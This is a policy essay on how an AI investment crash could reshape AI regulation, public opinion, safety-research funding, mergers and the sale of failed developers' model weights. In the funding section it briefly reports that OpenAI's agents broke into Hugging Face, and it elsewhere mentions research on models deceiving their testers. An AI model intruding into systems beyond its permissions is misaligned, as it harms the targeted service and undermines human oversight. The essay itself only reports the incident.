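| Mildenberger and Leiserowitz | The same people before and after | A change of mood that affected everyone equally |

Two researchers can read their own data correctly and still disagree about whether a recession reduced belief in climate change. Suppose national news about the recession reduced belief by eight points in every county, rich or poor. A researcher with national polls would see belief fall as unemployment rose and blame the recession. A researcher with a panel would find that belief fell equally among people who lost their jobs and people who didn't, and conclude that hardship had no effect.

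The review *Economic Conditions and Public Opinion on Climate Change* describes a similar pattern, in which concern about the environment has risen and fallen with the business cycle since the 1970s but has depended much less on people's own income and job status. This can't settle whether the recession or politics reduced concern, because the recession coincided with Obama's election, the Tea Party and a fight in Congress over a climate bill. The sociologists Brulle and Jenkins think both played a part. They found that the collapse of autumn 2008 reduced concern and that partisan leaders also had a large influence.

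The researchers also measured different things. Google reports each search term as a share of all searches, so interest in global warming can appear to fall just because more people are looking for work. The panel began on 7 October 2008, three weeks after Lehman Brothers failed, so it would have missed any change of mood in the first days of the panic. More than half of the people who started the first survey were missing from the second, although Mildenberger and Leiserowitz checked that this didn't alter their results.

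A later panel supports them. Evensen and colleagues (2021) questioned 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during the pandemic and a very deep recession. Respondents' concern about climate change had hardly fallen. But the British government was paying much of the wage bill, so many respondents had not felt the recession.

Legislators don't always wait for public attention. Britain's Climate Change Act became law in November 2008, while the government was supporting the banking system, because the main parties agreed on it. Only a handful of MPs voted against it. In the United States, the House narrowly passed a climate bill in June 2009, with unemployment at 9.5%, and the Senate never voted on it. The recession hit both countries, so the agreement between British parties explains the difference better than the economy does.

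AI safety would probably lose some attention in an economy-wide crash, and much more if one party decided that worrying about AI was a luxury. Advocates can do little about a recession, but they have more influence over whether AI safety becomes one party's issue, and AI still divides the parties less clearly than climate change does.

### What the public thinks of AI companies and AI rules

Americans already distrusted both companies and the government on AI before any crash. In a Pew Research Center survey from August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Yet 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far. *Regulation and Distrust* would lead us to expect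 this combination of distrust and concern about too little regulation.

In the spring of 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. But respondents weren't asked about losses to their pensions, and they had not yet seen share prices fall on the news that development might slow, so the poll doesn't show whether their support would last through such losses.

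Trust in government regulation of AI also depends on who is in government. In a 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats said they trusted the US to regulate AI effectively. After a crash, either party might oppose a new AI agency merely because the other would run it.

Opposition to data centres has affected votes and investment more than any of these opinions. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted $98 billion of projects that opponents blocked or delayed in three months of 2025. That August, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected a large project after residents objected to the water and power it would use. In November 2025, Democrats won two seats on Georgia's utility regulator with over 60% of the vote after campaigning on electricity bills. A year later, ballot measures on slowing construction did especially well in Ohio, according to Gioino.

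Local campaigns against data centers are an uncertain source of support for governing advanced AI, and a crash would make that support even less certain. If companies stopped building, many local groups would have achieved their goal and could disband. Others would find that they were paying for a substation built for an empty site, and would direct their anger at the utility. Neither group would have much reason to ask a legislator about testing models. The alliance between local groups and AI safety campaigners would last longer if they had already agreed on a shared demand, such as making developers disclose both their power use and their safety incidents.

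### What investors feared on 5 November 2026

Reporters quickly linked the worst day for AI shares to the midterm elections. Nam (2026), in *Fears about an AI crackdown after midterms sparks a $2 trillion rout*, attributed the fall to fear that a Democratic Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centres. The order of events supports only part of this explanation.

On Wednesday 4 November, the day after the vote, the Dow Jones index had its best day after a midterm election since 1982. But shares in some companies that depend on new data centres fell sharply. Gioino reports that Vistra, a power company, lost 14%, and Vertiv, which makes cooling and power equipment, lost 13%. Nvidia lost only 3%, and some of the largest technology companies rose. Investors who expected limits on data centre construction might well trade like this, since the limits would hurt builders and suppliers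 while making existing data centres more valuable.

Thursday was different. Asian markets fell overnight, with South Korea's main index down more than 5%, and the chip designers Qualcomm and Arm each lost about 11% after weaker earnings. The chipmaker AMD fell 17.3%, more than twice as much as GE Vernova, which sells power equipment to data centres. A pause on construction doesn't explain well why AMD fell so much further. The economic news was fairly good, and the interest rate on ten-year government debt fell slightly, as Stanciuc noted, so neither a weakening economy nor a jump in rates that day explains the losses. Shares in makers of everyday goods rose, which suggests that many investors were selling expensive AI shares rather than leaving the market as a whole.

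The election probably started the selling among builders on Wednesday, and doubts about the price of AI shares then turned it into a rout. The reporters' explanation may still matter more than the real causes, because voters and legislators will remember the headline. Gioino relates that some analysts had given CNBC a more reassuring interpretation, in which resistance to data centres could partly deflate an AI bubble without bursting it, because companies would overbuild less.

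### When voters blame regulators

If voters blame companies for a crash, legislators gain by restricting companies, and executives who object appear to be avoiding responsibility. If voters blame regulators, legislators have a much simpler remedy, because repealing a rule can take a single clause while drafting a new law takes months.

The United States went through both in quick succession in the 1930s. Between March 1937 and March 1938 the Dow lost nearly half its value. Charles Gay, president of the New York Stock Exchange, had blamed federal regulation for making trading too thin, and businessmen blamed Roosevelt's tax on profits that companies kept rather than paid out. Congress cut that tax sharply in 1938 and let it lapse the next year. Most economists now think tighter monetary and fiscal policy caused the slump.

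Securities regulation escaped blame because of a scandal. In March 1938 the New York Stock Exchange admitted that Richard Whitney, a former president who had led its fight against regulation, had been stealing from clients. The Securities and Exchange Commission used the embarrassment to push through a reorganisation that the Exchange's leaders had resisted for years. Whitney went to prison, and hardly anyone repeated Gay's complaint.

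People usually settle on a culprit before investigators have reported. Congress set up a commission to find the causes of the 2008 crisis, but it reported in January 2011, six months after Dodd-Frank became law. Its members split along party lines, and one Republican blamed government housing policy for the whole crisis. After an AI crash, people who already dislike regulation would hear that Democrats and data-centre bans caused it, as Trump has told them, and people who dislike AI companies would hear about hidden debt. Each party would be certain of its own culprit, so Congress might well do nothing.

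Advocates of AI rules could improve their position by having evidence ready before a crash. If regulators published figures on developers' debts and commitments during the boom, it would be harder to claim afterwards that a reporting rule had caused the losses. The lesson from Whitney's case is harder to apply, since nobody can plan for a scandal.

### Fear of causing a crash

The prospect of a crash can influence lawmakers even if none happens. In *The Market as Prison* (1982), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that markets automatically punish governments that threaten businesses' profits. Owners invest less and people lose jobs, without anyone organising it or making a threat. Politicians who want to be re-elected learn to avoid such policies, so businesses can get their way without having to argue for it.

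Market losses put similar pressure on legislators in September 2008, when the Dow fell 778 points on the day the House voted down the bank rescue, and members changed their minds within the week. The sell-off of November 2026 was a purer case of this pressure, because the Congress investors feared had not yet met. Its members will take their seats in January having seen what a vote against AI might do to their constituents' savings, whether or not the election caused the fall.

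This fear is hard to measure because it mostly stops legislators from introducing bills. Governor Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 gives a glimpse of it. He pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The state's budget also depends heavily on technology shares. Newsom had other objections, including that the bill covered large models whether or not people used them in risky ways, so the industry's importance was at most one reason for the veto.

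Lindblom's argument applies much more to limits on construction than to rules about safety. A pause on data centres removes sales that investors were counting on, while a duty to publish a safety framework costs a developer perhaps a few dozen salaries. The Nasdaq rose slightly on the day Newsom signed SB 53, which imposes such a duty. If legislators treat both kinds of rule as "AI regulation", the market's reaction to the expensive ones would deter them from passing the cheap ones.

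Legislators' fear of causing losses should ease after a crash, because those losses will already have happened. But they could still be accused of delaying the recovery, and a company restarting construction could choose among many desperate states. One way to avoid these problems is to pass a law during the boom that takes effect later, as Illinois did with its audits. The delay gives investors time to adjust, though it also gives lobbyists time to weaken the law.

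## Research funding after busts, and who pays for AI safety research

Illinois's audits begin in 2028 and will need people who can judge whether a developer's safety tests are any good. Few people can do that today, and many of them work for organisations that depend on donations. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI called in two main outside groups to analyse the attack. One of them, Redwood Research, had received $36 million eight months earlier from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety research (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that what Redwood provides "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

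AI safety research studies how to test, understand and control AI models so that they don't do serious harm. AI companies, governments and rich donors pay for nearly all of it, and an AI investment crash could leave all of them with less to spend. Funding for AI research as a whole has collapsed twice, in periods known as AI winters.

### The first AI winter

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked James Lighthill to review AI research. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, famous for his work on fluids. In his 1973 report, he supported research on industrial automation and on the brain but saw little value in trying to connect the two by building generally intelligent machines. One of his main reasons was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten actions at each step has 100 possible plans after two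 steps and ten billion after ten, so methods that solved toy problems failed on real ones.

The council then concentrated its support on a few universities, and Edinburgh, the leading centre, lost funding for its robot, Freddy. The historian Jon Agar found in *What Is Science For?* (2020) that the council had steered Lighthill's supposedly independent review before he wrote it. After an AI crash, officials who already doubted the value of AI safety research could commission a sceptical review in the same way.

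The American cuts were more gradual. The Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (renamed DARPA in 1972), had given researchers at a few universities millions of dollars a year with few conditions. In 1969 Congress told the department to fund only research with a direct military purpose, and in the mid-1970s a new DARPA director, George Heilmeier, demanded practical results. DARPA had spent about $15 million over five years on developing programs to understand speech. In 1976 a program from Carnegie Mellon University met the main target, a vocabulary of 1,000 words, but DARPA declined to pay for the next stage. It didn't fund speech research on a large scale again until the mid-1980s.

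Officials made these cuts because they had stopped believing that the research would soon be useful, which is the loss of credibility that Leicht fears. There was no crash in AI shares beforehand, since there were hardly any AI companies. The Carnegie Mellon researchers' experience suggests that meeting a target may not save a project once the funder has lost interest.

Funding took about ten years to recover, and it did so because governments feared competition from Japan, which had announced a national programme to build intelligent computers. In 1983 Britain responded with the Alvey Programme, worth £350 million over five years, of which the government paid £200 million. DARPA started its Strategic Computing programme the same year and spent about $1 billion on it over the next decade.

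### The second AI winter

The collapse of the late 1980s was closer to an investment crash. The market for the specialised computers that ran expert systems, worth roughly half a billion dollars a year, began to fall apart in 1987. Symbolics, the best-known manufacturer, went bankrupt in 1993. Government funding then fell too. Jack Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought most AI research was making too little progress and cut its funding sharply. Japan ended its AI programme in 1992 after spending about $400 million.

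AI didn't become fashionable again until after 2012, when a neural network (a program that learns from examples) from the University of Toronto won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Governments kept funding research in the meantime, though many scientists called their work machine learning or informatics to avoid the AI label. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, began funding a small group of neural network researchers in 2004, when few others were interested. Geoffrey Hinton, who led the group, also led the Toronto team that won in 2012.

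AI safety research has already benefited from a small early grant of this kind. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a summer programme started by students, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). That programme, now called MATS, runs several courses a year for about 100 people each and reports that over 80% of its former students work full-time on AI safety and security, some of them in government institutes. If a crash cut off small grants for a few years, nobody would notice the damage until much later.

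Safety researchers are more exposed to a funding bust than AI researchers were in 1990, in that they have fewer other funders to ask. A computer scientist then could drop the word "AI" and submit much the same proposal to a different programme. That would be harder for someone who studies whether models deceive their testers, though work on cybersecurity or software reliability could cover some of the same ground.

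### Public research budgets after 2008

Governments first protected research after the 2008 crash, and many cut it later. In February 2009 the American stimulus law gave the National Institutes of Health (NIH) $10.4 billion and the National Science Foundation $3 billion, to be spent within about two years. When the stimulus ran out, universities could no longer pay some of the people they had hired. Automatic budget cuts in 2013 reduced the NIH budget by 5%, or about $1.55 billion. The share of NIH applications that won a grant fell from about 22% in 2008 to about 17%.

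In *Public Investment in R&D in Reaction to Economic Crises* (2018), Pellens, Peters, Hud and colleagues studied about two dozen members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over roughly twenty years. They found that governments on average spent less on research when their economies shrank. The countries that were already strongest in innovation protected this spending better than the others, which widened the gap between them.

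Germany and Spain show how wide that gap could be. Germany raised the budgets of its main public research organisations by 3% a year up to 2010 and by 5% a year for the next five years. Spain's central government cut its research and development budget from about €9.7 billion in 2009 to about €5.9 billion in 2013, a fall of 39%. The damage was smaller than that fall suggests, because much of the budget consisted of loans to companies, and some of the loans were never taken up. Even so, Spain's research and development workforce fell from the equivalent of 222,000 full-time workers in 2010 to 200,000 in 2014. The country's research spending as a share of national income didn't return to its 2010 level until about 2020.

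Britain protected research funding better than it protected regulators. The October 2010 spending review cut the Health and Safety Executive's funding by 35% but froze the science budget at £4.6 billion a year, after scientists had persuaded the Treasury that research would help the economy grow. Inflation reduced the science budget's value by about a tenth over the next few years, and ministers cut spending on laboratories and equipment more deeply. The UK AI Security Institute might benefit from the same argument about growth, because it belongs to the science ministry and does research as well as testing.

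These budgets covered all of science, so they can't show how a government would treat AI safety research. After an AI crash, a minister might leave the total science budget unchanged but move money from AI to another field.

### Who pays for AI safety research now

Companies probably spend the most on AI safety research, but they rarely publish separate figures for it. Berger's letter says that safety researchers at the big AI companies can earn millions of dollars a year. At $2 million each, a team of 100 would cost $200 million a year before computing costs, more than Coefficient gave to all technical safety research in 2025. Company researchers also have full access to the most advanced models, which outsiders lack. But their employers decide what they study and publish, and can dismiss them when cash runs short.

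Governments fund AI safety research mainly through grants to universities and through their AI institutes, of which Britain's is by far the largest. The British institute also runs the Alignment Project, a grant fund that had grown to £27 million by early 2026. Part of that money came from OpenAI and Microsoft, so a crash could shrink this government-run fund too.

Philanthropists spent somewhat more than $500 million on AI safety in 2025, including policy work and training as well as technical research. The table lists the main funders. Its figures are rough, most for 2026 are mid-year estimates, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another's projects.

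| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Many large donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mainly Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic |
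| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | Its own investments, including early ones in Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nothing | $250 million | A stake of about a quarter of OpenAI |

Coefficient Giving dominates this list. It reports that its spending on technical safety research alone rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. Todd estimated in early 2025 that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Moskovitz and Tuna through Coefficient, and that many organisations relied on it for about 80% of their budgets. AI research funding was similarly concentrated in the 1970s, when one DARPA director's change of mind could halt a whole line of work.

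### How much of the money is in AI shares

Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, had $7.94 billion of assets in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Todd believed that year that it still held shares in Meta, now one of the four biggest spenders on AI data centres. The couple also invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved that stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit they haven't named so they wouldn't profit from it personally, according to a New York Times article quoted by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Macroscopic joined Anthropic's first two main funding rounds, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*.

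Anthropic itself is about to add far more. It went ahead with its share sale despite the market's falls, raising a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and trading began on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) puts their combined holding at about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. The pledge's value has changed a great deal in one year.

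| Date (2026) | Share price | Value of the founders' pledge |
|---|---|---|
| January | Not listed | About $21 billion |
| October, at the last private price | About $59 | $79 billion |
| 18 November, sale price | $83 | $112 billion |
| 19 November, first day's close | $97.17 | $131 billion |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | $111 billion |
| 4 December, close | $91.88 | $124 billion |

The January figure uses an estimate in Fortune (2026) of $3.7 billion for each founder. The last two prices come from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). The later values assume the founders sold no shares in the public offering.

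The founders can also change their minds. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and that the founders haven't decided when to give or to whom. They can't sell most of their shares for up to a year after the offering. Most other holders must wait up to 180 days, and many employees can't give away the bulk of their shares before spring 2027 (AsiaOne, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026). A crash in the winter of 2026–27 would therefore lower the value of these donors' shares before they could turn most of them into grants.

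About half of Anthropic's staff have joined its donation programme. For each share an employee pledges, the company adds three if the employee joined early enough, or one if not. The company issues new shares for the match, so it wouldn't need cash to continue after a crash, but the match would be worth less. The new shares shrink existing shareholders' stakes, as Weinberg points out in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, and shareholders might be less willing to accept this after heavy losses.

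Anthropic has also set up a Public Benefit Fund with 846.8 million of its shares, worth about $74 billion at the price on 23 November. The board may add another 2% of the company each time its value rises by half above a set level. The fund will therefore grow in a boom, when AI safety research already has plenty of donors. Anthropic hasn't said when the fund will start paying out, and much of the money may go to other causes, such as helping workers who lose their jobs to AI.

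It's too early to tell how closely Anthropic's shares follow other AI shares. On 23 November the Nasdaq jumped about 6% after Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive, while Anthropic's shares fell 1.4%. On 4 December chip shares fell 6.4% and Anthropic's rose 11%. Investors may see Anthropic as a company that gains when chips get cheaper, but a long crash that cut off its funding would probably hurt it too.

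Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy known as mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the danger grows, but the donor's shares rise, leaving more to spend on safety. If AI stalls, the donor loses money, but safety research needs it less urgently. Todd found this reassuring, but the hedge fails if debt problems drive down the shares while the models keep improving, as seems to have happened in autumn 2026. Critics also object that a donor who owns part of a developer loses money when rules restrain it, and may be reluctant to fund work that leads to such rules.

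Coefficient has tried to rely less on one couple's money. In 2025 it directed over $200 million from other donors, more than double the previous year's amount. But if many of its next donors are Anthropic employees, its funding may depend more on one company's share price.

### The lost FTX grants

AI safety groups have lost a major funder before. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at the FTX crypto exchange. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and perhaps $1 billion, largely to reduce risks from AI and pandemics. By September it had committed about $160 million. FTX collapsed in November, and the fund's staff resigned at once, warning that it probably couldn't honour many of its grants.

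Some grantees then worried about money they had already received. When a company goes bankrupt, the people winding it up can try to recover payments it made beforehand. The Center for AI Safety had received $6.5 million, and in 2023 FTX's new managers went to court to obtain its records. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed to return about $27 million. Other people had left their jobs to start projects that FTX would have paid for, and now had to find a new funder or a new job.

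That same week, the other big funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient), paused most new commitments on long-term risks while it worked out how much it could spend, though it invited stranded FTX grantees to apply. It had less money because Meta's shares fell 64% in 2022. Earlier that year it had cut its planned grants to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, from $500 million to $350 million. The two funders' fortunes came from different industries, crypto and social media, but shrank at the same time.

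AI safety funding recovered about three years after FTX collapsed. By 2025 Coefficient was giving nearly as much to technical AI safety alone as the FTX fund had committed to all its causes. But OpenAI released ChatGPT less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and the boom that followed made donors more worried about AI and also richer, with Meta's shares nearly tripling in 2023. After an AI crash, safety researchers couldn't count on an AI boom to restore their funding.

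In other ways, a fall in share prices would be less harmful than a fraud. A donor who lost half a fortune would still have money to give, and probably nobody would demand the return of old grants.

### A worked example: a funder with 60% of its wealth in AI shares

Suppose a foundation has $8 billion, about as much as Good Ventures had in 2024, and keeps 60% of it in AI shares. It spends 5% of its wealth each year, roughly the minimum that American law requires of private foundations. It has already promised half of this year's $400 million to multi-year projects.

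| | Before | AI shares fall 50% | AI shares fall 50%, other assets fall 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $4.8 billion | $2.4 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Other assets | $3.2 billion | $3.2 billion | $2.56 billion |
| Total | $8 billion | $5.6 billion | $4.96 billion |
| Year's budget at 5% | $400 million | $280 million | $248 million |
| Already promised | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
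| Left for new grants | $200 million | $80 million | $48 million |

In the second column, the foundation loses 30% of its wealth, but its money for new grants falls by 60% because it still pays the grants it has already promised. In the third column, money for new grants falls by 76%. New organisations and people changing careers would suffer most, as they did in 2022, while established groups with multi-year grants might notice little until their grants came up for renewal.

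The foundation could keep spending $400 million a year. If its remaining $5.6 billion earned 4% a year, the money would last about 21 years. Anyone who believes the most dangerous period for AI will come within a decade has a good reason to do this. Trustees who want their foundation to last forever would cut spending, which is legal because the required minimum payout falls along with the assets.

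A funder that owns only AI shares would lose half its wealth. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would drop from $74 billion to $37 billion, which is still more than four times the 2024 assets of Good Ventures. At 5% a year it could give away $1.85 billion, and even a small part of that would greatly increase funding for AI safety. The risk is that organisations will hire now in expectation of money that hasn't arrived, as some did with FTX.

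A fall in donations also matters less if money isn't what limits research. Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers' time is scarce, and in late 2025 only three people were investigating its technical safety grants. If, for example, they could review only $300 million of good proposals a year, cutting the available money from $1 billion to $500 million wouldn't reduce the amount they granted. Funders have been hiring to remove that limit, though, and the more they succeed, the more a crash would reduce grants.

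### Cheaper researchers and cheaper computing

A crash would let safety funders, as well as the British institute, do more with the same money. Coefficient says it can't match what the big AI companies pay, and Berger told Smith that government AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff.

The best evidence that downturns help public employers hire good people comes from schools. In *Weak Markets, Strong Teachers* (2020), Markus Nagler, Marc Piopiunik and Martin West compared Florida teachers who started work in recessions with those who started in better times. The recession teachers raised their pupils' maths scores by about a tenth of a standard deviation more, apparently because able people who would otherwise have taken better-paid jobs went into teaching. An AI institute could benefit in the same way if it were allowed to hire.

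Leading AI researchers have more choices than most job-seekers. When IBM was in deep trouble in 1993, two leaders of its pioneering language research, Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, left for Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund. Researchers who lost their jobs in an AI crash could go to banks, chip designers or surviving AI developers. Safety groups would have the most success recruiting people who were already interested in the work but had stayed away because of the pay.

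Over a longer period, a crash might reduce the supply of researchers. After the dot-com bust, the share of new American undergraduates who planned to study computer science fell by about 60% in four years. The universities that produce most computer science PhDs awarded over 40% fewer bachelor's degrees in the field in 2007 than in 2004. AI institutes could therefore hire easily for two or three years and then face a shortage of graduates, perhaps just as investors returned and companies began to outbid them again.

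Cheaper computing would help academics more reliably. In the earlier example, a chip costs 97 cents an hour in normal times and 30 cents after a bankruptcy sale, so a laboratory with $100,000 could buy about 103,000 hours before the crash and 333,000 after it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that heavy AI work wears chips out quickly, so some second-hand chips would be unreliable. But a university group can restart a failed experiment, and it doesn't need the newest chips to study how an open-weight model behaves. Findings about open-weight models may not hold for developers' private models.

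If researchers and computing both cost 30% less, the foundation in the example could buy as much with $280 million as it had bought with $400 million. It would have to spend the money before the best people found other jobs, and hold enough cash or bonds to avoid selling shares at the bottom of the market. Anthropic's founders and staff can't prepare this way yet because they can't sell most of their shares.

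## Mergers, rescues and safety spending at companies short of cash

A crash would change the companies an AI regulator oversees, even if the regulator kept its money and staff. Some developers would sell themselves to richer rivals, and others might ask for public money or look for costs to cut.

### How busts leave fewer companies

When weak companies fail in a bust, strong ones buy what remains. In the telecoms crash, 23 companies went bankrupt, including WorldCom, and half a million people lost their jobs, according to MacCarthy. Local phone companies later bought both WorldCom's successor and its main rival, AT&T. In 2008 and early 2009, JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, Bank of America took over Countrywide and Merrill Lynch, and Wells Fargo took over Wachovia.

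| American industry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Long-distance calls | AT&T and WorldCom took about 60% of revenue in 2000 | Two local phone companies owned both by early 2006 |
| Mobile phones | Concentration index of 2,151 in 2003 | 2,848 in 2008; the top two companies soon had 60% of subscribers |
| Banks | About 8,500 insured banks in 2007 | About 6,500 in 2014; three banks held roughly 30% of deposits by 2009 |
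| Audit firms for the largest companies | Five in 2001 | Four from 2002 |

The index for mobile phones adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares, so four equal companies score 2,500 and a monopoly scores 10,000.

The busts explain only part of these changes. The five largest American banks held 17% of the industry's assets in 1970 and 52% in 2010, and most of that rise came before the crisis. The seven regional phone companies the government created in 1984 had already merged into four by the time telecoms shares collapsed. A crash mostly speeds up mergers that companies wanted anyway and weakens the case for stopping them. American antitrust agencies have long accepted a "failing firm" defence, which allows a merger if the company for sale would otherwise close and no less dominant buyer exists.

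Only a few companies train the most capable models, so even one or two mergers would matter. MacCarthy suggests that Microsoft might take over OpenAI's management, technology and engineers if OpenAI failed. Something similar happened in March 2024, when Microsoft hired two of Inflection AI's three founders and most of its staff, and paid about $650 million, largely for the right to use its models. Although Microsoft never bought the company, the British competition authority decided that the deal counted as a merger, and cleared it. Inflection had been one of seven companies that made voluntary safety promises at the White House eight months earlier, and those promises still applied to it after it lost the researchers who could have kept them.

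### Easier to inspect, harder to punish

Canada's banks are the usual example in favour of having a few big companies. Six banks hold most of the country's banking assets, one federal office supervises them, and none of them failed in 2008. But the office had kept fairly strict capital rules, and the government helped the banks by buying C$69 billion of their mortgages. An AI institute with thirty testers could put ten on each of three developers, but only three on each of ten. The big developers would also have lawyers and security staff who could answer the institute's questions.

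If mergers left only three AI developers, punishing one of them would be harder, as prosecutors learned with the audit firms. In 2002 they charged Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, with obstructing justice. Its clients left, and it collapsed before the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005. That August the Justice Department had a strong criminal case against KPMG, one of the four remaining large audit firms, for selling illegal tax shelters. Instead of going to trial, it let KPMG admit wrongdoing and pay $456 million, partly because few people wanted only three firms left to audit America's large companies.

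The banks had the same protection after 2008. In 2012 HSBC paid $1.9 billion for failures that let drug cartels launder money, but US prosecutors didn't take it to trial. Britain's finance minister had warned American officials that a prosecution could unsettle the financial system. A few months after the settlement, the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks were so large that it "does become difficult for us" to prosecute them.

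The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 was drastic, but customers could switch to OpenAI or Google while Anthropic's models were offline. If only two American developers remained, and hospitals, banks and the armed forces all used one or the other, officials would be much more reluctant to take a model offline. A flaw in one model would also affect many more users at once.

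Regulators can reduce this problem with penalties that don't put the company out of business. They could block one dangerous model while leaving the older ones on sale, or place an outside monitor inside the company, as prosecutors did with HSBC. Easier inspection is the better-supported benefit of concentration, but it helps only if officials are willing to act on what they find.

### Who could buy a failed developer

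A developer might also fail and have no rich rival to rescue it. In an American bankruptcy, the managers or a trustee can sell the company's property if a judge approves. The judge can approve a lower bid that is better in other ways, but the managers' main duty is to get as much as possible for creditors. Those creditors could include a chip supplier or a private credit fund that has no position on safety.

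Foreign buyers would face review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that can ask the president to block foreign purchases of American businesses. A 2018 law extended its reviews to some smaller stakes in companies with critical technology and confirmed that they cover deals arising from bankruptcy.

The committee had already reviewed foreign bids for bankrupt companies. In 2002 the Hong Kong conglomerate Hutchison Whampoa and a Singapore company agreed to buy the bankrupt network company Global Crossing. Hutchison withdrew the next year when officials objected, and the Singapore company completed the purchase alone after accepting security conditions. The battery maker A123 Systems, which had won a federal grant of $249 million, went bankrupt in 2012, and the Chinese company Wanxiang bought most of it for about $257 million. The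 committee approved the sale, and an American company bought A123's defence business separately.

When the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt, it owned about 8% of Anthropic, a frontier AI developer. In 2024 its new managers sold most of the stake. The biggest buyer, an investment company linked to Abu Dhabi's government, paid nearly $500 million. The shares had no voting rights, so the buyer got no say over Anthropic's models.

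The rules have gaps when someone buys pieces of a developer instead of the whole company.

| What the buyer gets | Who could stop a foreign buyer | Who could stop a careless American buyer |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company | The foreign investment committee | Antitrust agencies, but only to protect competition |
| The weights alone | The committee, if the sale amounts to a business; the Commerce Department, by a special order | Perhaps the bankruptcy judge |
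| Chips | The Commerce Department, through export licences | Nobody |
| Staff | Nobody, though trade-secret law limits what they may take | Nobody |

Model weights are the most worrying item for sale, because a buyer can copy them and needs far less computing to run a model than to train one. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licenses to export the weights of the most advanced private models, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. In June 2026 the department showed that it could still restrict particular models by order, but it would have to learn of a sale in time to stop it.

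A bigger gap is that no federal agency checks whether an American buyer of a model can keep it secure or has a safety team. If an AI company goes bankrupt, a 1986 Supreme Court ruling might offer some protection. The Court held 5–4 that a bankrupt waste company's trustee couldn't abandon a site full of contaminated oil in violation of state safety laws. A state could make a similar argument against a trustee who stopped paying for the servers that kept a dangerous model secure, but no court has decided whether the ruling extends that far.

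Legislators could decide before a crash how a failed developer's model weights would be protected. The Dodd-Frank Act requires the largest banks to write "living wills" explaining how they could close without a rescue, and nuclear plant operators have to set money aside for dismantling their reactors. A developer's safety framework could similarly say who would guard the weights if it ran out of money, and the developer could pay for a year or two of secure storage in advance, which would cost little compared with training a model. The developer's chips are less dangerous than its weights, and if Congress adopted Ramzanali's public cloud, a public laboratory could bid for them.

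### Falling below the revenue thresholds

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York uses the same revenue threshold, and OpenAI and Anthropic are far above it.

Suppose a smaller developer earned $900 million in 2027, then laid off staff after a crash and earned $400 million in 2028. It would have to publish and follow a safety framework until January 2029, when that duty would end even though its model was just as capable as before. In California it would still have to report serious incidents, but the law's fines apply to large developers. If Google then bought it, Google's revenue would count and the full duties would return.

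The California law may not cover someone who buys only the weights. It defines a developer by who trained the model, so a new company that bought a bankrupt developer's model and only sold access to it could argue that it had trained nothing. It would also have no revenue from the previous year. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have made anyone who acquired all the rights to a model responsible for the developer's duties. The governor then had the bill rewritten to follow California's law more closely.

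Revenue is a poor measure of danger even without a crash. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it sold anything. Legislators reasonably chose the revenue threshold to spare start-ups and universities, but they could keep a developer covered by the law for as long as anyone ran its model. The EU's AI Act already relies mainly on the amount of computing used in training, and its maximum fine can't drop below €15 million however little the company earns.

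### Why an AI company is not a bank

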